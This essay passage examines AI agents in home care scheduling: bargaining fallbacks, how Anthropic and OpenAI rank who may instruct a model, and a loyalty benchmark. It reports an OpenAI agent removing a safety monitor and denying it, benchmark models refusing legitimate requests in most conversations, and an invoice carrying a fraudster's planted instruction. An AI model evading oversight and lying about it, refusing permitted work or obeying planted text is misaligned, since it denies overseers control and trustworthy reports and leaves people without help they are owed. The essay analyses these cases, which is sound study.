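*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests focusing less on involving people in training AI and more on making AI accountable to those it affects. It compares AI with unelected officials, whose decisions people can accept if elected bodies oversee them indirectly and the officials give reasons that others can challenge. This approach would spare Ruth the 50 questions. But verification rules already have some democratic oversight, since Congress passed the law and state governments run the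 programmes, and a worker can still struggle to get a wrong record changed. Being given reasons she could challenge would help her more than indirect oversight would.

### Is the fallback fair?

In the worked example, every party gets zero if they fail to agree. A real payer may be able to impose its own system. If it would impose tracking, each party's fallback is its score for tracking (9, 4, 2 and 2). The payer does worse under both other systems, so the Nash product selects tracking, as strict priority for the payer would.

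A less powerful payer's only fallback might be to close the programme and spend the money elsewhere. If the others' fallbacks stay at zero, attestation remains the choice until the payer's fallback rises to about 6.9. When the parties are dividing money, by contrast, even a slightly better fallback changes the result. Suppose a payer and an agency can save $100 by cooperating. If neither gets anything without a deal, maximising the Nash product gives them $50 each. If the payer could save $40 alone, the payer gets $70 and the agency $30.

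The Nash product therefore favours whoever has the best fallback if there is no deal. Ruth's fallback may be a nursing home, or a morning in bed until her daughter arrives, so she may accept a deal that is only slightly better. This is a reasonable prediction of how bargaining would go, but a poor measure of what Ruth is owed.

Law can change the fallback, as the Idaho settlement did by protecting existing patients' budgets until the new tool is ready. The state therefore has more to lose from delay than those patients do.

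## Ranked authority and loyalty in AI agents

Companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually rank the parties who may give a model instructions rather than trying to add up everyone's preferences. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked party. The developer comes first, then the business that builds a product on the model, then the person who uses the product. This resembles strict priority, except that the developer gives users some protections that the business cannot remove.

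### How Anthropic and OpenAI rank the parties

In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the principals are Anthropic, *operators* and *users*, and Claude should trust them in roughly that order. An operator is a business that builds a product on Claude, and a user is someone who talks to Claude through that product. Claude should treat an operator much as an employee treats a reasonable employer, and follow ordinary instructions without asking for the reasons. If an agency limits Claude to questions about shifts, Claude should decline a worker's request for help with a tax form.

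An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not direct Claude to work against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can seek help elsewhere, give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a more formal ranking. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. It calls the business that builds the product the "developer". Most of the examples in this table are invented.

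| Level | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Never help to build a biological weapon |
| System | OpenAI | Apply stricter rules to a user under 18 |
| Developer | The business that builds the product | Discuss only shifts |
| User | The person using the product | Speak Spanish |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Avoid swearing |
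| No authority | Nobody | A sentence in a file that the model opens |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. This is a sensible default for a chatbot, but in home care it can leave Ruth in bed.

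In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly face situations that their instructions do not cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found its ranking of authority, the chain of command, "fundamentally unchanged". However, the rule on controlling side effects and telling people about them moved down from a root principle to a user-level one, which an explicit instruction can override.

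OpenAI's protections for users are weaker in other companies' products than in its own. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI commits to telling people about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, but it only encourages other businesses to do the same. OpenAI expects businesses that restrict their users too heavily to lose out to competitors. That reasoning works for someone choosing a shopping app but not for a home care worker, because her agency chooses the software and she would have to change jobs to avoid it.

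OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the main argument for ranked authority. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. This is a good reason not to let a model overrule an agency whenever the model disagrees. But OpenAI also made a moral choice for everyone when it ranked businesses above users.

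Both companies are describing what they intend. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec. A week before the October update, it reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### People outside the ranking

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions from people who are not its principals as information. If Ruth's daughter writes in an email that the agency must send Carol, Claude learns what the daughter wants but does not have to arrange it. Claude should still be honest with these people and consider their wellbeing. When it negotiates for someone, it should be considerate to the other side without representing their interests.

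OpenAI also gives such people some protection but no authority. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company's "care" value includes attending to the circumstances of people the model's work affects. The new Spec puts more emphasis on not exposing private information, according to Mowshowitz, and lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk.

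A good reason to ignore instructions from outsiders is that a fraudster could otherwise hide one in an invoice and get the agency's software to pay it. But a patient's request can also reach the model as text in a file. Giving neither text any authority blocks the fraud, and the patient then depends on the agency having told the model to respect her wishes.

### A call about the eight o'clock visit

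CareMatch, HHAeXchange's matching tool, could apply these rankings in home care. HHAeXchange says the tool scores an agency's workers for an open shift, then contacts the best matches, first through an app and then by text. If a worker needs more prompting, a voice and text agent explains the details, asks when she is free and can suggest other shifts. The software records every response and uses what it learns to make its next approach to that worker more effective. Agencies choose how much to automate, and coordinators can step in at any point. In the company's survey of providers, 37.6% named scheduling and filling shifts as the task they most wanted AI to handle.

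Suppose Denise is ill and a voice agent of this kind phones Marta about Ruth's visit at eight. Ruth has asked for anyone but Marta, and this time a coordinator has typed the request into her file, where the software can read it. Marta, who is tired and does not know about the request, asks whether refusing the shift will mean fewer shifts for her later.

Marta's rank is not obvious. The software vendor buys access to the model, so it is the operator, or the developer in OpenAI's terms. The agency gives its instructions through the vendor's product. The coordinator who asked for a substitute may be the user, which would make Marta a third party.

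With an OpenAI model, Marta's rank could depend on how the vendor wrote the program. Her words carry a user's authority if the program passes them to the model as a user's message, but no authority if it passes them on as the output of a telephone tool. If Marta asks the agent not to ring before seven in future, the model should comply in the first case unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids it. In the second case, her request is only information. She has no way of knowing which design the vendor chose. Anthropic's definition leaves a similar doubt because it depends on the role a person plays in the conversation.

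Marta's question has a clearer answer because Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with everyone, whether or not they are its principals. Claude could decline to discuss future shifts, but it could not tell Marta that refusing is safe if it isn't. If she counts as a user, Claude should also tell her that it cannot help with the question, which would at least prompt her to ask the coordinator.

OpenAI's honesty value supports the same conclusion, since it covers what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. But businesses can change most of the Spec's rules, which are defaults, and an agency could probably have the agent avoid the subject. A script that falsely reassured hundreds of workers might breach OpenAI's ban on using its models for manipulation "at scale", in the ordinary sense of that phrase, though the Spec is unclear about how serious the deception would have to be.

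An honest model also needs the facts to help Marta. HHAeXchange says that CareMatch records workers' responses, but it does not say whether a refusal lowers a worker's score. A voice agent with no access to the scoring rules could truthfully tell Marta that it does not have that information. It would be more useful if the agent also told her that the software will record her refusal and named a coordinator who knows the consequences. Even that would be new information for workers who did not know that software was matching them to shifts.

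### What Ruth's request counts for

Ruth is not on the call and gives the agent no instructions. If the agency has told the agent to respect patients' requests, her request carries the agency's authority, and the agent should not have phoned Marta. If the agency has told it only to fill every shift by seven, the agent has her request on file as information, not as an instruction.

Under the new Spec, the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and check with the person who gave it when they might not endorse the result on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. An agency that wants its shifts filled probably does not want to send a worker whom the patient will turn away. The agent should therefore ask the coordinator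 before it calls Marta, because cancelling after she has accepted would take a shift away from her.

If the coordinator replies that nobody else is free and Marta must go, OpenAI wants a model to give a warning and then let people decide. Anthropic's Claude could also object, and it may refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but a visit from a worker Ruth dislikes would usually not be that serious. Ruth cannot veto the visit under either company's ranking.

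The agent would then have to decide what to tell Marta. Under OpenAI's guidance on context, the model must keep private information in the setting where it belongs. KIberblick reports the example of a user who has told the model that she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. By that standard, the agent should not repeat Ruth's complaint to Marta. But Marta has an interest in knowing, before she tries to help Ruth wash, that Ruth may refuse. The ranking does not settle this conflict, because it determines whose instructions prevail, and neither woman has given any.

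Ruth's preference for a later visit from Carol over an eight o'clock visit from Marta raises the same difficulty. A ranking can put the agency's instructions first, but if the agency has never said how long a patient should wait for a familiar worker, the model has to use its judgement or ask. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several principles already support their answers. A model could learn from such examples to stop a suspicious payment without learning how to choose between Ruth's morning visit and Marta's day off.

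### How loyal are AI agents to the party they represent?

A vendor might have its voice agent simply take the agency's side. Li and Shi (2026) tested whether language models can be loyal in this way. Their benchmark contains 75 tasks. In each one, a principal gives the agent a job, some private facts and limits, and the agent then deals with another party over several messages. A second language model plays that party and tries to extract information or concessions.

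The tasks cover six kinds of failure. Four can arise when an agent sells a car with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000. The agent might reveal the minimum, give in to an offer of $11,500, hint that the seller is desperate, or write the minimum into an advertisement. The fifth is betraying a third person's confidence, such as by naming a witness in an internal investigation. The sixth is refusing to do what the principal wants. In one task, the agent fails if it withholds a sourdough recipe that a baker has asked it to send to a colleague.

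Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the tasks. Each task came in three versions: without loyalty instructions, with a set of loyalty rules, and with those rules plus a label showing who was speaking. They ran the resulting 108 conversations five times per model.

| Model | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.3% |
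| Qwen3-32B | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.3% |

The bottom three models failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of conversations, while they leaked a secret in 3%. The top nine refused in 14% and leaked in 12%. The same split appeared on 24 new tasks, where GPT-5 failed in 93% of conversations. A voice agent that refuses too often would keep the agency's secrets but might also refuse to give Marta the address.

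The loyalty rules tell the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger and any claims of urgency from that party as negotiating tactics. In single runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 44% to 76%. They also led an agent to mistake its own principal for the opponent in nine of 12 test conversations. Labelling the speaker reduced this to three.

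These rules would suit a car sale better than a call to Marta. If she says she has nobody to look after her child at eight, an agent that treats this as a tactic will press her to accept. The rules also favour a vague refusal, such as "I can't discuss that", because a specific one reveals what the agent is hiding. That protects the agency's scoring method, but it also keeps Marta from learning that the software scores her.

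Li and Shi tried further training, a different reward and more data, but none produced a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused. They think the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural. Most of these experiments retrained small models with 8 billion parameters, so they are better evidence against those methods than for a general limit. Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.7. Training it to withstand adversarial agents inadvertently made it less honest. Opus 4.8, which did not get that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The more honest model would be better for Marta, though the agency might prefer the other one.

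The failure rates can't reliably predict how often agents would fail in home care. People can use rapport and pressure that a simulated opponent may not, and developers have released newer models since. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for phone disputes and so has an interest in the problem. The main limitation is that the benchmark mostly measures whether the principal got what it wanted. Its judges count deception as a failure, but an agent could get a perfect score while leaving the other party badly off.

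### One shared agent or one for each party

The agency's voice agent is a shared agent with ranked principals. Everyone deals with it, and it puts the agency's instructions before the worker's. The alternative is to give the agency, Marta and Ruth separate agents, each loyal only to its own principal. Marta's agent could then ask about refusals on every call, and Ruth's could insist on Carol.

Separate agents may make the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings where people shared resources, and groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

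Suppose ten home care patients each have a one in ten chance that their worker is ill on a given day, and the agency keeps three standby workers, each of whom can cover one visit. If a shared agent sends the standby workers wherever they are needed, a patient goes without a visit only when more than three workers are ill on the same day. This leads to about one missed visit every ten weeks. Now suppose each patient has a loyal agent, and the three fastest agents reserve the standby workers for their own patients every day. The other seven patients have no cover, so together they miss an average of 0.7 visits a day, or 49 in ten weeks.

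Each of the fast agents served its patient well. Telling one of them to be less selfish would not help much unless the others also stopped reserving standby workers. The agents could agree to pool those workers, but they would then need a common rule and someone to enforce it, which is much of what a shared agent provides.

The best argument for a shared agent is that it can see the whole schedule and move a worker to the patient who needs her most. It also protects people who could not manage an agent of their own. Ruth may forget to tell her own agent that she is frightened of Marta, but a rule in the shared agent against sending rejected workers would apply to her anyway.

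However, *Worse Together* supports an agent that serves everyone, and one that ranks the agency first might not. If the agency is paid for each visit but not for continuity, its agent has a reason to keep all three standby workers busy but not to match them with patients they know.

The case for separate agents is strongest when one party's gain is another's loss. Suppose the agency would pay Marta a bonus of up to $8 for the eight o'clock shift and she would accept $3. If a shared agent ranks the agency first and has learned from earlier calls how little Marta will take, it can offer her $3 and save the agency $5. A human agent acting for both sides would at least have to tell each of them and get their consent. An agent loyal to Marta would keep her minimum secret and might get her $5.50, but it might also hold out for $9, and then nobody comes and Ruth stays in bed. Marta could also tell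 her own agent that her back hurts without worrying that the agency would use this to give her fewer shifts.

Using two agents also makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If each failed its principal in 20% of conversations, roughly the rate of the weaker models in Li and Shi's top nine, and the failures were independent, at least one would fail in 36% of conversations.

Unequal resources are a serious objection to separate agents. The agency can afford a better model and can learn from thousands of calls which arguments persuade tired workers. Marta's agent would have only Marta's own history to draw on. Patients with a capable agent could also send the coordinator requests all night, while those without one waited. Giving everyone the same model would help, but Marta would still lack the agency's records.

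A shared agent does not remove this inequality, because whoever pays for it usually writes its instructions. The agency is then paying for a higher rank instead of a better advocate. Fixed protections can limit the harm if they cover everyone on the call. Marta should get a truthful answer about refusals whether or not a programmer has classed her as a user.

The shared agent looks better for standby workers, provided that it must respect patients' refusals and someone checks whom it leaves without care. Marta needs help that the agency does not direct when dealing with her bonus or a dispute over her recorded hours. Public money could pay for that help, as it does for support brokers in self-directed care. However, a payer that funded an agent for Ruth would still decide how good a model she got.
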